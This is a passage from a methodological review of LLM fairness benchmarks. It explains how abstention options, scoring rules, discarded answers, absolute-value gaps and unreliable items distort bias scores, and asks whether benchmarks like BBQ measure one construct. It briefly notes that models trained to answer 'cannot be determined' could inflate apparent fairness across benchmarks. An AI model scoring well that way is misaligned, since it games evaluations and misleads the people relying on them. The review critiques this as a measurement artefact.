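The usual score can't be further from zero than the share of non-neutral answers, which is 0.06 here. Even if all 60 non-neutral answers had been stereotyped, the model would have looked fair. If five benchmarks all offer "cannot be determined" as an option, five scores near zero may show only that the model has learned to choose it.

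Many benchmarks keep this option. *Robust Bias Evaluation with FilBBQ* includes it in every question, as does ImplicitBBQ, a version from *The Dentist is an involved parent, the bartender is not* (2025) that hints at people's identities instead of stating them. A developer who trains a model to decline this type of question could therefore improve its scores on many related benchmarks at once.

Neutral answers also reduce the power of significance tests. A split of 45 to 15 would occur by chance about once in 7,000 tries. With 200 questions and the same rates, the split would be 9 to 3, which is not significant (p = 0.15), so several benchmarks of this size could all fail to detect the lean.

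The results of Boufaied and colleagues show how much the two calculations can differ. On ambiguous questions that combined race with social class, Gemma 3 gave neutral answers 82% of the time and had a bias score of 0.05. Llama 3 gave neutral answers 46% of the time and had a bias score of 0.01. Dividing by the share of answers that named somebody raises the scores to about 0.28 for Gemma and 0.02 for Llama. Llama guessed far more often, but its guesses hardly followed the stereotypes. On questions about race and gender, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 named nobody, so the second calculation would require dividing by zero.

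A model can also appear less biased because it gives more neutral answers. In the study by Paxton and colleagues, quantization reduced the number of biased answers in 26 of the 50 cases. In 20 of these, the model also chose the neutral option more often when the text contained the answer. The clearest case was the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2, where one form of quantization cut biased answers by 15.1 percentage points but raised wrong neutral answers by 16.0 points and correct neutral answers by 11.3. Accuracy barely changed, from 43.3% to 42.9%. The quantized model had mostly become more likely to answer that it couldn't tell, which would probably look like a reduction in bias on any benchmark with this option.

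The 20 cases out of 26 are weaker evidence than they seem, because the percentages of the different kinds of answer have to add up to 100. When biased answers become less common, some other kind of answer must become more common.

Removing the neutral option reveals preferences but, like a comparative question, can exaggerate slight ones. Paxton and colleagues removed this option from questions that their models had originally answered "unknown". As the Qwen and Gemma models got larger, they gave more anti-stereotyped answers to negative questions (such as who stole something) but more stereotyped answers to non-negative ones (such as who was honest). In BBQ, both of these kinds of answer name the group that the stereotype doesn't target, so the larger models may have avoided naming the stigmatised group, whatever the question. These answers would partly cancel out in a score that combines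 both types of question.

Reporting both calculations reveals the problem. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) reports both for a model that chose the neutral option in 97% of ambiguous questions. The second calculation uses only the other answers, about 30 per 1,000 ambiguous questions, so it needs a large benchmark to be reliable.

### Scoring rules

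*In-Depth Look at Word Filling Societal Bias Measures* (2023) separates the sentences of StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs from their scoring methods, since researchers can apply either method to other data. They can also score both benchmarks with the same method, which makes the two less independent.

*An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* (2021) scored CrowS-Pairs in much the same way as StereoSet. It compared the words that differ between the two sentences in a pair, such as "trailers" and "mansions" in a pair about alcoholics, instead of the words they share. The survey made this change because of doubts about the original rule, but the new rule could favour a sentence just because it contains a more common word. StereoSet's scores have the same weakness, so if the stereotyped words happened to be more common in both benchmarks, both would show a lean toward stereotypes.

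In *Textual Entailment and Token Probability as Bias Evaluation Metrics*, Felkner, Lim and May (2025) tested how much the scoring method matters by comparing two methods on the same stereotypes. They used WinoQueer, a benchmark of stereotypes about LGBTQ+ people based on a survey of that community. Its original score is the percentage of sentence pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the stereotyping sentence. They adapted the benchmark to test textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For example, the model might have to judge whether *Robin is unreliable* follows from *Robin is gay*, and then whether it follows from *Robin is straight*. The new score is the percentage of cases in which the model rates the stereotype as more likely to follow for the LGBTQ+ person. The ideal score on both tests is 50%.

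The two methods hardly agreed. Felkner and colleagues tried eight ways of converting the entailment results into a score, and the highest *r*² between any of these and the probability score was 0.328. They also compared nine models before and after training on text about LGBTQ+ people, once on news and once on tweets. The probability score fell in all 18 comparisons, but the entailment score fell in only ten. The table shows four of the models before and after training on tweets.

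| Model | Probability score, before | After | Entailment score, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Large Cased | 70.7 | 56.9 | 63.2 | 70.7 |
| RoBERTa Base | 69.2 | 54.3 | 73.5 | 77.7 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 55.8 | 38.7 | 59.9 | 72.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 66.2 | 36.7 | 60.5 | 48.3 |

A researcher who scored several benchmarks by probability might have found that this training reduced stereotyping on all of them. The entailment scores would have contradicted that finding for about half of the models.

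The probability scores may still be right, because the entailment test may be unreliable. The entailment scores often disagreed with one another, and only five of the 28 possible pairs of conversion methods had an *r*² above 0.5. Felkner and colleagues also had to train every model on about 400,000 entailment examples before using this test. They attribute the differences to the scoring methods because the stereotypes were the same, but the extra training may have undone some of the earlier changes.

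A mistake in calculating scores can make them agree closely. On disambiguated questions about race and gender, Boufaied and colleagues report bias scores of 0.94 to 0.99, out of a maximum of 1, for five of their six models. These models answered 84% to 93% of the questions correctly. On a balanced set of questions, a model with 93% accuracy couldn't score above 0.14, even if every wrong answer followed a stereotype.

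The likely explanation is that the question set was unbalanced or that the analysis misclassified its questions. Each model's overall accuracy was within 0.01 of its accuracy on questions where the stereotype matched the correct answer, although its accuracy on the other questions was quite different. This would happen if nearly all the questions counted as stereotype-matching. A model would then get a bias score close to 1 just by answering correctly from the text, and more accurate models would appear more biased.

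### Missing answers

Before scoring, a program usually has to extract an answer from the model's response, and researchers often discard responses it can't parse. In the neutral-option example, suppose the program recognises only a single letter, and the model adds an explanation to 500 of its 940 neutral answers. Dropping those 500 doubles the score to 30/500, or 0.06. A change that made the model explain its answers more often could therefore appear to increase bias on every benchmark scored by this program.

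*AMEL* (2026) studies how earlier messages in a conversation affect a model's judgments. Its scoring program couldn't extract a yes or no from 5,965 of 84,088 responses (7.1%). The rate was 28.4% for Qwen3 30B and 22.3% for Claude Opus 4.6, which often gave long answers about what the judgment depended on. The rate also differed between experimental conditions by far more than chance would explain, so dropping these answers could have created a false effect. Dropping them made little difference in this case, since the average effect was the same without Claude Opus. *AMEL* also recalculates the result with every missing answer set to the value that would distort it most, and fairness researchers could do the same.

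Refusing to help some groups more often than others may itself be unfair. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) tested whether seven common measures of bias in text would detect this. Three used word lists and four used language models as judges. Researchers usually remove refusals before applying such measures, so Kashif and colleagues put them back.

None of the seven measures correctly identified the difference in refusals. One word list counted refusals as unbiased, so including them made the gap between nationalities look smaller. Another, HurtLex, seemed to detect the problem only because its list contained the word "can" and the refusals contained "can't". The language models used as measures either flagged most responses as biased or rated refusals as unbiased. A team could use all seven measures and get no warning that its model refuses some nationalities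 more often.

### Generation settings

Saito and colleagues found the unstable rankings of diffusion language models mentioned earlier by testing three models on 10,000 questions from an open-ended version of BBQ. They ran each model with 24 combinations of settings: three sizes for the block of text it works on at once, two rules for choosing which words to fill in first, and four speeds. Every model's bias score on ambiguous questions changed by more than 40% across these settings.

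Missing answers may have contributed. The models had to put their final answers in a box, and the researchers excluded answers that weren't boxed. Formatting failures became more common at higher speeds, especially for Dream-7B, so its scores at those speeds are less reliable.

Saito and colleagues used only one benchmark, but a research team will often use the same settings for all its benchmarks. If a fast setting makes one model look more biased than another on BBQ, it could well do the same on related benchmarks, and the results would agree until somebody changed the speed. (A tendency to choose the first option, or to recognise test questions, could cause similar problems.)

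The researchers then trained the models to be less biased. The average scores fell, but they still depended heavily on the settings. After one type of training, LLaDA ranked anywhere from first to last among the three models. Its score for age bias fell from 0.465 to 0.118, and adding a penalty for treating groups differently reduced it to as little as 0.003. But the training data were another 10,000 questions made the same way as the test questions. LLaDA may have partly learned to answer "neither" to questions in this format, which would lower its score on other descendants of BBQ too.

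### Scores that are always positive

If a model is fair, its signed scores will vary by chance, slightly above zero on some benchmarks and slightly below on others. Requiring consistent results works partly because chance rarely pushes several scores in the same direction. This protection against chance agreement is lost when researchers use the absolute value of a score, or the gap between the highest and lowest groups, because neither can be negative.

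Suppose the true score is zero and the measured score *X* varies around it in a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*. The average absolute value is

$$\mathbb{E}|X| = 2\int_0^\infty \frac{x}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-x^2/2\sigma^2}\,dx = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} \approx 0.80\,\sigma$$

An unbiased model will therefore have an average absolute score of 0.80 standard deviations on every benchmark. The gap between the highest and lowest groups is larger still, and it grows with the number of groups because each new group has a chance of being the highest or the lowest. If *F*(*x*) is the probability that one group's score is at most *x*, the expected gap between *k* groups with no real differences is

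$$\mathbb{E}[R_k] = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\left[1-F(x)^k-\bigl(1-F(x)\bigr)^k\right]dx$$

The term in square brackets is the probability that *x* lies between the lowest and highest scores. The table gives the result for normally distributed scores. The last column applies it to a model that answers "yes" half the time for every group, with 100 independent questions per group.

| Groups | Expected gap, in standard deviations | Expected gap in "yes" answers |
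|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 | 5.6 points |
| 3 | 1.69 | 8.5 points |
| 4 | 2.06 | 10.3 points |
| 6 | 2.53 | 12.7 points |
| 10 | 3.08 | 15.4 points |

With six groups, a completely fair model would show an average gap of nearly 13 points by chance. If researchers only tested whether the gap was above zero, they would find "bias" on every benchmark, always with the same sign. Comparing the gap with those found after shuffling the group labels avoids this problem, because the shuffled data have chance gaps too.

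Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that the problem affects most common measures of differences between groups. For the variance of the groups' scores, they calculate the exact size of the error. With *K* groups, true variance *V* and a standard error of *σₖ* for each group, the expected estimate is

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat V] = V + \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sigma_k^2$$

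If a model is 80% accurate for every group and each group has 50 people, sampling error adds 0.8 × 0.2 / 50 = 0.0032 to the variance of the measured group accuracies. Those accuracies would have a standard deviation of about 5.7 percentage points across groups, even though the true accuracies are equal.

Researchers can subtract the extra term, but they often calculate confidence intervals by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new samples from their own data, and this adds a second layer of noise. Lum and colleagues therefore correct for both layers. On a well-known income dataset, the usual measures found significant differences between groups that were no longer significant after the correction. The problem is worst for small groups, and some combinations of race and gender in that dataset have fewer than 50 people.

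More noise can also look like more bias. If quantization makes a model's answers less stable without favouring any group, the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring groups tends to grow on every benchmark. Researchers could then wrongly conclude that quantization consistently increases discrimination.

*AgentFairBench* reports this mistake in an early draft of its own. Each of its applicant and patient profiles comes in six versions that differ only in the name, which suggests a Black, white or Hispanic woman or man. That draft compared the gap between the six versions with the difference between two runs of the same version. The gap was about 2.4 times as large, and the researchers took this as evidence of substantial disparity. But the ratio would be about 2.25 (2.53 / 1.13) even if the names had no effect.

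Yes-or-no decisions have the same problem. If a model approves 10% of applications at random, two versions of an application will get different decisions 18% of the time. With six versions, at least one decision will differ from the others 47% of the time, or 2.6 times as often.

In the corrected analysis, the researchers ran each version several times to measure how much the model's scores vary by chance. They used this to estimate the gap that chance would produce among six versions, taking into account that some profiles get more variable scores than others. They could calculate both ratios for 40 combinations of model, type of decision and prompt. The gap exceeded the noise in 32 of these with the original method and in ten with the corrected one. *AgentFairBench* attributes these ten to the model giving almost the same score every time, which makes the estimated noise close to zero and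 the ratio unreliable.

The researchers also shuffled the names within each profile to test whether some groups consistently scored higher than others. For this test, they calculated each group's average score over all the profiles and measured the gap between those averages. They couldn't use the average gap within profiles, because shuffling six scores doesn't change the highest or the lowest. After a correction for multiple tests, four of 34 results were significant, all for hiring. In each, applicants with white male names had the lowest average score, between 1.4 and 2.7 points out of 100 below the highest group. With only five names per group, the design can't separate an effect of race and gender from an effect of the particular names.

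## Whether different benchmarks measure the same bias

Fairness benchmarks could disagree even without artefacts like these, because they may measure different things. Bias could be a single property, so that a model with a lot of it does badly on every benchmark, or it could be a label for several largely unrelated tendencies. Psychologists have long had the same problem with traits such as shyness. They use the word "construct" for a property that can't be observed directly and has to be inferred from test results.

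### The matrix of traits and methods

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) gave psychologists a way to check what their tests measure. Tests of the same construct should agree (convergent validity), and tests of different constructs should not (discriminant validity). Researchers need to check both, since two tests can agree only because they use the same method. To do this, they measure at least two traits with at least two methods each and put all the correlations in one table.

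The invented example below does this for gender bias and age bias. Each bias has a multiple-choice benchmark and a free-text benchmark, and another language model scores the free-text answers. The numbers are correlations across many models, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The numbers in brackets show each benchmark's reliability, which is how closely its results would match on a fresh sample of its own items. Lancaster University's *Multitrait-multimethod matrix* explains that these should be the highest values in the table.

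| | Gender, multiple choice | Age, multiple choice | Gender, free text | Age, free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, multiple choice | (0.80) | | | |
| Age, multiple choice | 0.64 | (0.80) | | |
| Gender, free text | 0.16 | 0.00 | (0.80) | |
| Age, free text | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.64 | (0.80) |

The two gender benchmarks hardly agree (0.16), but the two multiple-choice benchmarks agree fairly well (0.64) even though they are about different groups. These numbers follow from a simple formula for a model's score:

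$$x = 0.4\,T + 0.8\,M + \sqrt{0.2}\,E$$

*T* is the model's bias on the trait in question, *M* is its reaction to the format (such as how readily it chooses a neutral option) and *E* is random error. The three are independent, and each has a variance of 1. Benchmarks that share only the trait correlate at 0.4² = 0.16, and benchmarks that share only the format correlate at 0.8² = 0.64.

Suppose a team has only multiple-choice benchmarks and compares two of them, both about gender. The correlation will be 0.16 + 0.64 = 0.80, and four-fifths of it will come from the shared format. The team can't find this out without a second format and a second trait, so the result will look like excellent convergent validity.

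### Fifty-six benchmarks and 53 models

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to 56 benchmarks. Existing benchmarks don't combine every trait with every method, so the researchers grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was meant to measure and compared their rankings of 53 models. Bias was one of the eleven concepts, and its benchmarks included BBQ, Discrim-Eval, Difference-Awareness and parts of DecodingTrust.

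Before comparing the rankings, they removed four benchmarks that were saturated, meaning that nearly all models got nearly the same score. They counted a benchmark as saturated if the gap between the best and the median model was less than 5% of the scale. One of the removed benchmarks measured stereotypes.

Model rankings were fairly consistent across reasoning benchmarks and across knowledge benchmarks, but often inconsistent across bias benchmarks, where many of the correlations were close to zero or negative.

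The researchers then compared scores for gender and race. If the benchmarks measured gender bias and racial bias as such, a model's gender score on BBQ should resemble its gender score on DecodingTrust more than its race score on BBQ. Instead, the average correlation between gender and race scores from the same benchmark was 0.72 higher than the average correlation between different benchmarks' scores for the same characteristic. The latter was therefore at most 0.28, since no correlation can exceed 1. The difference between the two averages was 0.66 among older models and 0.78 among newer ones.

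This looks much like the invented matrix, though some of the similarity within a benchmark may be real. Training a model not to guess about women in BBQ questions probably also teaches it not to guess about race in them.

Desai and colleagues found that BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with tests of reasoning than with other tests of bias. The average absolute correlation was 0.15 higher for reasoning (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). This is plausible, because a model that names the pensioner in the ticket-machine question may have followed a stereotype or failed to notice that the text doesn't give the answer. The result matters because developers often report no bias score other than BBQ's, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.

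Differences in model size could have contributed to this result, because larger models tend to do better on almost everything and these models ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, found that the common factor behind different capability scores is often a stand-in for model size. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't remove the effect of general ability. Unreliability in the other bias benchmarks could also have contributed, because even a good measure of bias won't correlate strongly with unreliable benchmarks.

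In a separate analysis of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared scoring format predicted similar model rankings better than a shared concept did. Benchmarks that used a language model as the judge produced especially similar rankings, but nearly all of them were refusal benchmarks, so it is hard to tell whether the format or the concept explains the similarity. One multiple-choice refusal benchmark is more informative, because its rankings were closer to those of other multiple-choice benchmarks than to those of other refusal benchmarks.

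Desai and colleagues also looked at individual answers. They used a standard formula from educational testing for the probability that model *m* gets item *i* right:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_m-b_i)}}$$

Here *θ* is the model's underlying trait and *b* is the item's difficulty. For each pair of benchmarks, the study compared a version of this formula with one trait per model to a version with a separate trait for each benchmark. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, separate traits improved predictions by 0.012 for pairs that shared a capability concept and by 0.032 for pairs that shared a safety concept. So benchmarks for the same safety concept seem to have less in common than benchmarks for the same capability concept, but only three of the benchmarks in this analysis were about bias.

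### Ten benchmarks of gender bias

Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, ran ten benchmarks of workplace gender bias on ten frontier models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.2. The benchmarks had 268 items in total, between 12 and 40 each, and covered 40 occupations. The researchers rebuilt all ten from published designs instead of running the original code, so the originals might give different scores.

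Two of the ten benchmarks, BBQ and BiasAsker, were saturated. BiasAsker asks the model to compare groups, and the median model called them equal 98% of the time. On BBQ, differences between models accounted for only 0.5% of the variance in scores. Jeong and colleagues found that training models to follow instructions mainly teaches them to abstain, which would produce this saturation. But a benchmark can be saturated for only some models and topics. When Guey and colleagues added six weaker models, the share of variance on BBQ due to differences between models rose to 10.8%. BBQ questions about age separated even the frontier models well.

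The table shows the other eight benchmarks. Positive scores mean the model favours men or follows a stereotype, and negative scores mean it favours women. Sign stability is how often the average signed score kept its sign when the researchers resampled the items. For reliability, they split each benchmark's items in half and compared how the two halves ranked the models. "None" means the estimate was negative.

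| Benchmark | Task | Average absolute score | Average signed score | Sign stability | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked Personas | Describe a person | 0.57 | +0.57 | 100% | 0.39 |
| WinoBias | Resolve a pronoun | 0.27 | +0.27 | 98% | 0.57 |
| OpinionQA | Answer an opinion survey | 0.19 | +0.19 | 100% | 0.04 |
| Discrim-Eval | Make a yes-or-no decision | 0.04 | 0.00 | 51% | None |
| BOLD | Write freely | 0.06 | −0.04 | 90% | None |
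| Reference Letters | Write a reference | 0.14 | −0.04 | 52% | None |
| Hiring | Choose between equal candidates | 0.39 | −0.37 | 100% | 0.56 |
| BiasLab | Agree or disagree with mirrored statements | 0.38 | −0.38 | 95% | 0.11 |

### Detection and direction

Guey and colleagues report that all eight benchmarks detected gender bias, because the 95% confidence interval for each average absolute score excluded zero. This test is too easy to pass, because noise alone makes absolute scores positive on average, and resampling the ten models to calculate the intervals doesn't correct for this. Even BiasAsker would count as detecting gender bias by this test, though Guey and colleagues describe it as detecting almost nothing.

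Sign stability is a better guide than the average absolute score. Reference Letters and Discrim-Eval kept their signs in 52% and 51% of resamples, about what chance would produce, so they give no good evidence of an overall lean in either direction. A fair model could also get the study's average absolute score of about 0.04 on Discrim-Eval if each item scores +1, 0 or −1 and the model treats the man and the woman differently, at random, on two or three of 30 items.

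BOLD's lean was fairly stable but tiny. That leaves five benchmarks with reasonable evidence of a lean. BiasLab is borderline, since a two-sided test at the 5% level would require a sign stability of about 97.5%.

Marked Personas, WinoBias and OpinionQA show bias toward men or stereotypes, while Hiring and BiasLab show bias toward women. Guey and colleagues attribute the difference to format. In their view, models reproduce stereotypes in what they write by default but overcorrect when they have to choose a person or take a position. If so, both sets of results could be right, but neither would support a general claim that the models favour men or women.

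The explanation is plausible but rests on few benchmarks. OpinionQA also makes the model choose an answer, yet it sides with free writing. Hiring has only 12 items, and the researchers created both it and BiasLab themselves. Three of the nine models with a Hiring score didn't favour women at all. (Claude Sonnet 4 has no score because it refused every question.)

The scale also counts as positive both stereotyping, such as always describing nurses as women, and favouring women, such as always hiring the woman. For a nursing job, both tendencies would lead a model to choose the woman, but for an engineering job, stereotyping would lead it to choose the man. Some of the apparent contradiction may therefore come from putting both tendencies on one scale.

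### Ranking the models

Guey and colleagues then tested whether the eight benchmarks ranked the models in a similar order. They used Kendall's *W*, which is 1 if all the rankings are identical. For *m* benchmarks and *n* models, where *Rᵢ* is the sum of the ranks that model *i* received,

$$W = \frac{12\sum_{i=1}^{n}(R_i-\bar R)^2}{m^2(n^3-n)}$$

Eight random rankings give an average *W* of 1/8, or about 0.12. For the nine models with complete scores, *W* was 0.07 (p = 0.83). It would have had to exceed 0.23 to be significant.

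Benchmarks this noisy could hardly have agreed, however. Random error in two tests weakens the correlation between them:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\text{reliability}_1 \times \text{reliability}_2}$$

If OpinionQA and BiasLab measured the same bias, their expected correlation would be only √(0.04 × 0.11), or about 0.07. The same formula, applied to all eight benchmarks with negative reliabilities counted as zero, gives an expected *W* of about 0.21 if they all measured the same bias with only random error. A study with these benchmarks would therefore usually miss the 0.23 threshold even if they shared a single construct. The observed *W* of 0.07 is some evidence against a single construct, but it provides little evidence about partial overlap.

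The researchers ranked the models by absolute score, which may also have hidden some agreement. A model counted as more biased the further its score was from zero in either direction. Gemini 3 Flash scored higher than Kimi K2 on both Marked Personas (0.68 against 0.50) and BiasLab (−0.17 against −0.35), so Gemini was less favourable to women on both benchmarks. But by absolute score, Gemini is more biased on Marked Personas and Kimi is more biased on BiasLab.

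When Guey and colleagues repeated the test with signed scores, *W* rose to 0.21 (p = 0.09). They dismiss this as agreement about which models favour women rather than about which are most biased, but that is still agreement about bias. A *W* of 0.21 is about what eight noisy tests of the same lean would produce, but it is also within the range of chance, so we can't tell from this study whether the benchmarks measure the same bias.

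### Six weaker models

Frontier models may be too similar for any benchmark to rank them. To test this, Guey and colleagues added six older or smaller models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. If similarity was the only problem, both reliability and agreement should have improved.

Only reliability rose, from 0.39 to 0.71 for Marked Personas, from 0.11 to 0.22 for BiasLab and from 0.04 to 0.13 for OpinionQA. For the six benchmarks run on both groups, *W* was 0.13 across all 16 models, which is not significant, and 0.11 for the six weaker models alone (p = 0.68). Only two of the six benchmarks rated the weaker group as more biased than the frontier group.

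Guey and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks probably measure different things, though they don't consider this proven. The control supports this conclusion less than it seems to, because most of the benchmarks were still unreliable. Even if Marked Personas and BiasLab measured the same bias, their new reliabilities would limit their expected correlation to about 0.40, and the limit for BiasLab and OpinionQA would be 0.17. The researchers didn't run Hiring or WinoBias, their two most reliable benchmarks, on the weaker models.

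### Class and age

Guey and colleagues repeated the study for social class and age with the eight benchmarks that aren't specific to gender. The benchmarks' rankings of models by class bias agreed no better than chance (*W* = 0.10, p = 0.82). The format again seemed to matter. In the Hiring benchmark, models chose the working-class candidate over the elite one in 273 of 278 decisions, but their free descriptions of people still leaned mildly toward stereotypes. Because nearly every decision went the same way, Hiring could hardly rank the models by class bias, much as BBQ couldn't rank them by gender bias.

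For age, the rankings did agree more than chance would predict (*W* = 0.32, p = 0.012). This result covers only seven models, because GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 refused to choose candidates by age and Gemini 3 Flash gave no usable answers to OpinionQA. It also depends on which benchmarks are included. For gender, the study's rule was to leave out saturated benchmarks. Leaving out the two that were saturated on gender from the age analysis as well raises the p-value to 0.054. Leaving out instead the two that barely separated the models on age, BiasAsker and OpinionQA, lowers *W* to 0.26 and raises the p-value to 0.14.

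The second exclusion is easier to justify, since BBQ was saturated on gender but not on age. Either way, the agreement on age is no longer significant under the study's own rules. This doesn't rule out agreement, because removing benchmarks also reduces the test's power. The format pattern didn't hold for age either, where Hiring favoured younger candidates and BiasLab leaned against the stereotype.

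### Two other comparisons

*Quantifying Metric and Model Agreement in Bias Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Asgari, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared seven bias measures on eight models and nine collections of text. Measures of the same general type often gave unrelated results. HONEST, which looks for hurtful sentence completions, was independent of toxicity measures, although both score text the model writes. StereoSet's test and another measure, both based on probabilities, were uncorrelated.

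The DeepSeek family reversed the bias rankings that most of the other models produced. Asgari and colleagues warn that a method for reducing bias in one family may therefore not work in another.

Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues (2025), in *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?*, tried to remove the obvious reasons for benchmarks to disagree. They tested five models for gender and nationality bias, using the same 31 nationalities in every test. The first test measured accuracy on BBQ. In the second, a language model judged the models' answers to about 350 provocative questions, such as why men are so bad with children. The third measured how much the tone of the responses changed when only the group mentioned in the prompt changed.

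The rankings still differed. For nationality bias, Llama 3.1 8B ranked last on BBQ, second with the judge and third on tone. For gender bias, Flan-T5 XL ranked first with the judge and last on tone. Berrayana and colleagues compared the rankings by eye, and with only five models, some large differences would occur by chance.

Their examples suggest that scoring caused some of the disagreement. In one BBQ question, the speaker invites a British friend and an Iranian friend to an event and wishes only the Iranian had come because the other was rude. Llama answered that it couldn't tell which guest was rude, and BBQ counted this as an error. The judge, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, was one of the five models under test, and it also scored some answers oddly. When asked why men are obsessed with sports, Flan-T5 replied that they are competitive and got 7 out of 10, where 10 is unbiased.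 A Llama model gave a longer answer about social and historical factors and got 5, which is low enough to count as biased.

### An earlier dispute about internal measures

Researchers had a similar dispute over internal and external measures of bias in word embeddings, the lists of numbers that older language systems used to represent words. They can use WEAT, the most common internal measure, to check, for example, whether words for men are closer to career words and words for women are closer to family words.

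In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020), Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues increased and decreased the bias in many sets of embeddings to test whether WEAT predicted bias in systems that resolve pronouns or detect hate speech. They found no reliable correlation across tasks and languages. Delobelle and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2021 and, according to *A Survey on Multilingual Large Language Models* (2024), recommended testing fairness in actual tasks rather than using measures based on embeddings.

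In *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, Katô and Miyao (2024) suspected that the two kinds of metric had measured different biases. WEAT's standard word lists cover careers and family, mathematics and the arts, or science and the arts, whereas WinoBias covers specific occupations. With the standard lists, the correlations between WEAT and WinoBias were between −0.22 and 0.11. When WEAT used the occupations and pronouns from WinoBias instead, they were between 0.83 and 0.91.

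This is strong evidence that a mismatch in subject can hide a real relationship. But Katô and Miyao also used the WinoBias words to choose which bias to increase or decrease in the embeddings, so both measures responded to the same deliberate change. The shared words may also have raised the correlation, as shared biographies may have done in Orgad and Belinkov's experiment. For hate speech, the correlations stayed between −0.23 and 0.33 even with matched words. Katô and Miyao suggest this is because WEAT and WinoBias both test direct links between words, whereas a hateful word doesn't always make a message hateful.

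A newer internal measure for large language models does better in its creators' tests. *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets* (2025) reports correlations close to 1 with one measure of biased output in two Gemma models, and 0.71 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

### Noisy tests or different constructs

Benchmarks may disagree because they measure the same bias with a lot of noise or because they measure different biases. Scoring artefacts can also cause disagreement, as the BBQ question about the rude guest shows.

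Longer benchmarks would help to separate the first two explanations. To raise a benchmark's reliability from *r* to *r*\*, researchers have to multiply its length by

$$k = \frac{r^*(1-r)}{r(1-r^*)}$$

Guey and colleagues calculate that reaching a reliability of 0.8 on similar frontier models would take about 38 items for Hiring (which now has 12), 248 for Marked Personas (40) and 1,000 for BiasLab (32). These are rough estimates, because the current reliabilities are very uncertain. If two benchmarks, each with a reliability of 0.8, correlated at only 0.1, random error couldn't be the main reason, because benchmarks that reliable could correlate at up to 0.8.

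The results of Desai and colleagues are evidence against noise as the whole explanation. Unless scores for the same characteristic were negatively correlated across benchmarks, gender and race scores from the same benchmark must have had an average correlation of at least 0.72. Very noisy scores couldn't correlate so strongly. The benchmarks were therefore measuring something stable but largely specific to each benchmark. It could be a different kind of bias, the models' reaction to each benchmark's format, or both.

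When two benchmarks consistently show bias in opposite directions, the difference is also hard to explain by chance. But the benchmarks may still rank models in the same order. If one benchmark scores every model higher than the other does by the same amount, their scores can fall on opposite sides of neutral without changing the ranking.

Some constructs don't require their parts to agree. Desai and colleagues give the example of the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns. It adds up five signs, including heart rate and breathing, and is useful even if those signs are only weakly related. A bias score could combine hiring decisions, pronouns and descriptions of people in the same way. The total might be useful, but a result on one part would not confirm a result on another.

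Morehouse, Swaroop and Pan (2025) argue in *Rethinking LLM Bias Probing Using Lessons from the Social Sciences* that researchers can learn from conflicting bias results. They describe one study in which language models consistently paired men's names with jobs like surgeon, and another in which a model gave similar ratings to men's and women's résumés of comparable quality. Both findings can be right if the bias affects associations between words but not judgments of detailed applications. The conflict would then reveal a boundary condition, a circumstance that determines whether an effect appears. Researchers could follow up with new experiments, such as gradually removing information from the résumés to see when the bias returns.

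They also recommend matching the test to the question. In research on people, attitudes toward Afrocentric hair predicted responses to a case of workplace hair discrimination better than general attitudes toward Black people did. By the same logic, a researcher studying bias in hiring should prefer a hiring benchmark to a general stereotype test.

Researchers can explain away any disagreement between benchmarks by inventing a boundary condition afterwards. Morehouse and colleagues accept that some conflicts are genuine contradictions. To tell these from conflicts that a boundary condition does explain, researchers have to predict where an effect will appear and test the prediction on new benchmarks. Guey and colleagues' format explanation did well in such a test for class but badly for age.

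For cross-benchmark consistency, the two explanations have different implications:

| Claim | If the benchmarks are noisy tests of one bias | If they measure different biases |
|---|---|---|
| Bias is present | Agreement is strong evidence, and a failure on one short benchmark means little | Agreement shows that several biases are present, and a failure on one doesn't cast doubt on the others |
| Bias has a given direction | Opposite signs should be rare and should disappear with more items | Opposite signs can both be right |
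| Model A is more biased than model B | Longer benchmarks should reveal a common ranking | There may be no overall ranking, only one for each kind of bias |
| An intervention changes bias | The effect should have the same sign on every benchmark once they have enough items | The intervention can reduce one bias and leave another unchanged or make it worse |

Benchmarks that rank models differently may still give the same result on whether an intervention reduces bias. Two benchmarks could rank a hundred models in unrelated orders and both show less bias after the same retraining.

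None of the three recent studies of gender bias, bias measures or nationality bias directly tested whether different benchmarks measure the same bias. The embedding experiments came closer because the researchers deliberately changed the amount of bias. In Katô and Miyao's experiment, WEAT and WinoBias scores changed together when both tests targeted the bias that had been changed, but scores on WEAT and the hate-speech tests did not.

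## Whether agreeing benchmarks predict behaviour in ordinary use

Some critics think agreement between artificial tests, such as WEAT and WinoBias or BBQ and StereoSet, hardly matters unless it predicts what a model does for its users. Psychologists call a test's ability to predict behaviour outside the test predictive validity. A written driving exam has predictive validity if people who do well on it also drive well, regardless of how closely its results match those of other written exams.

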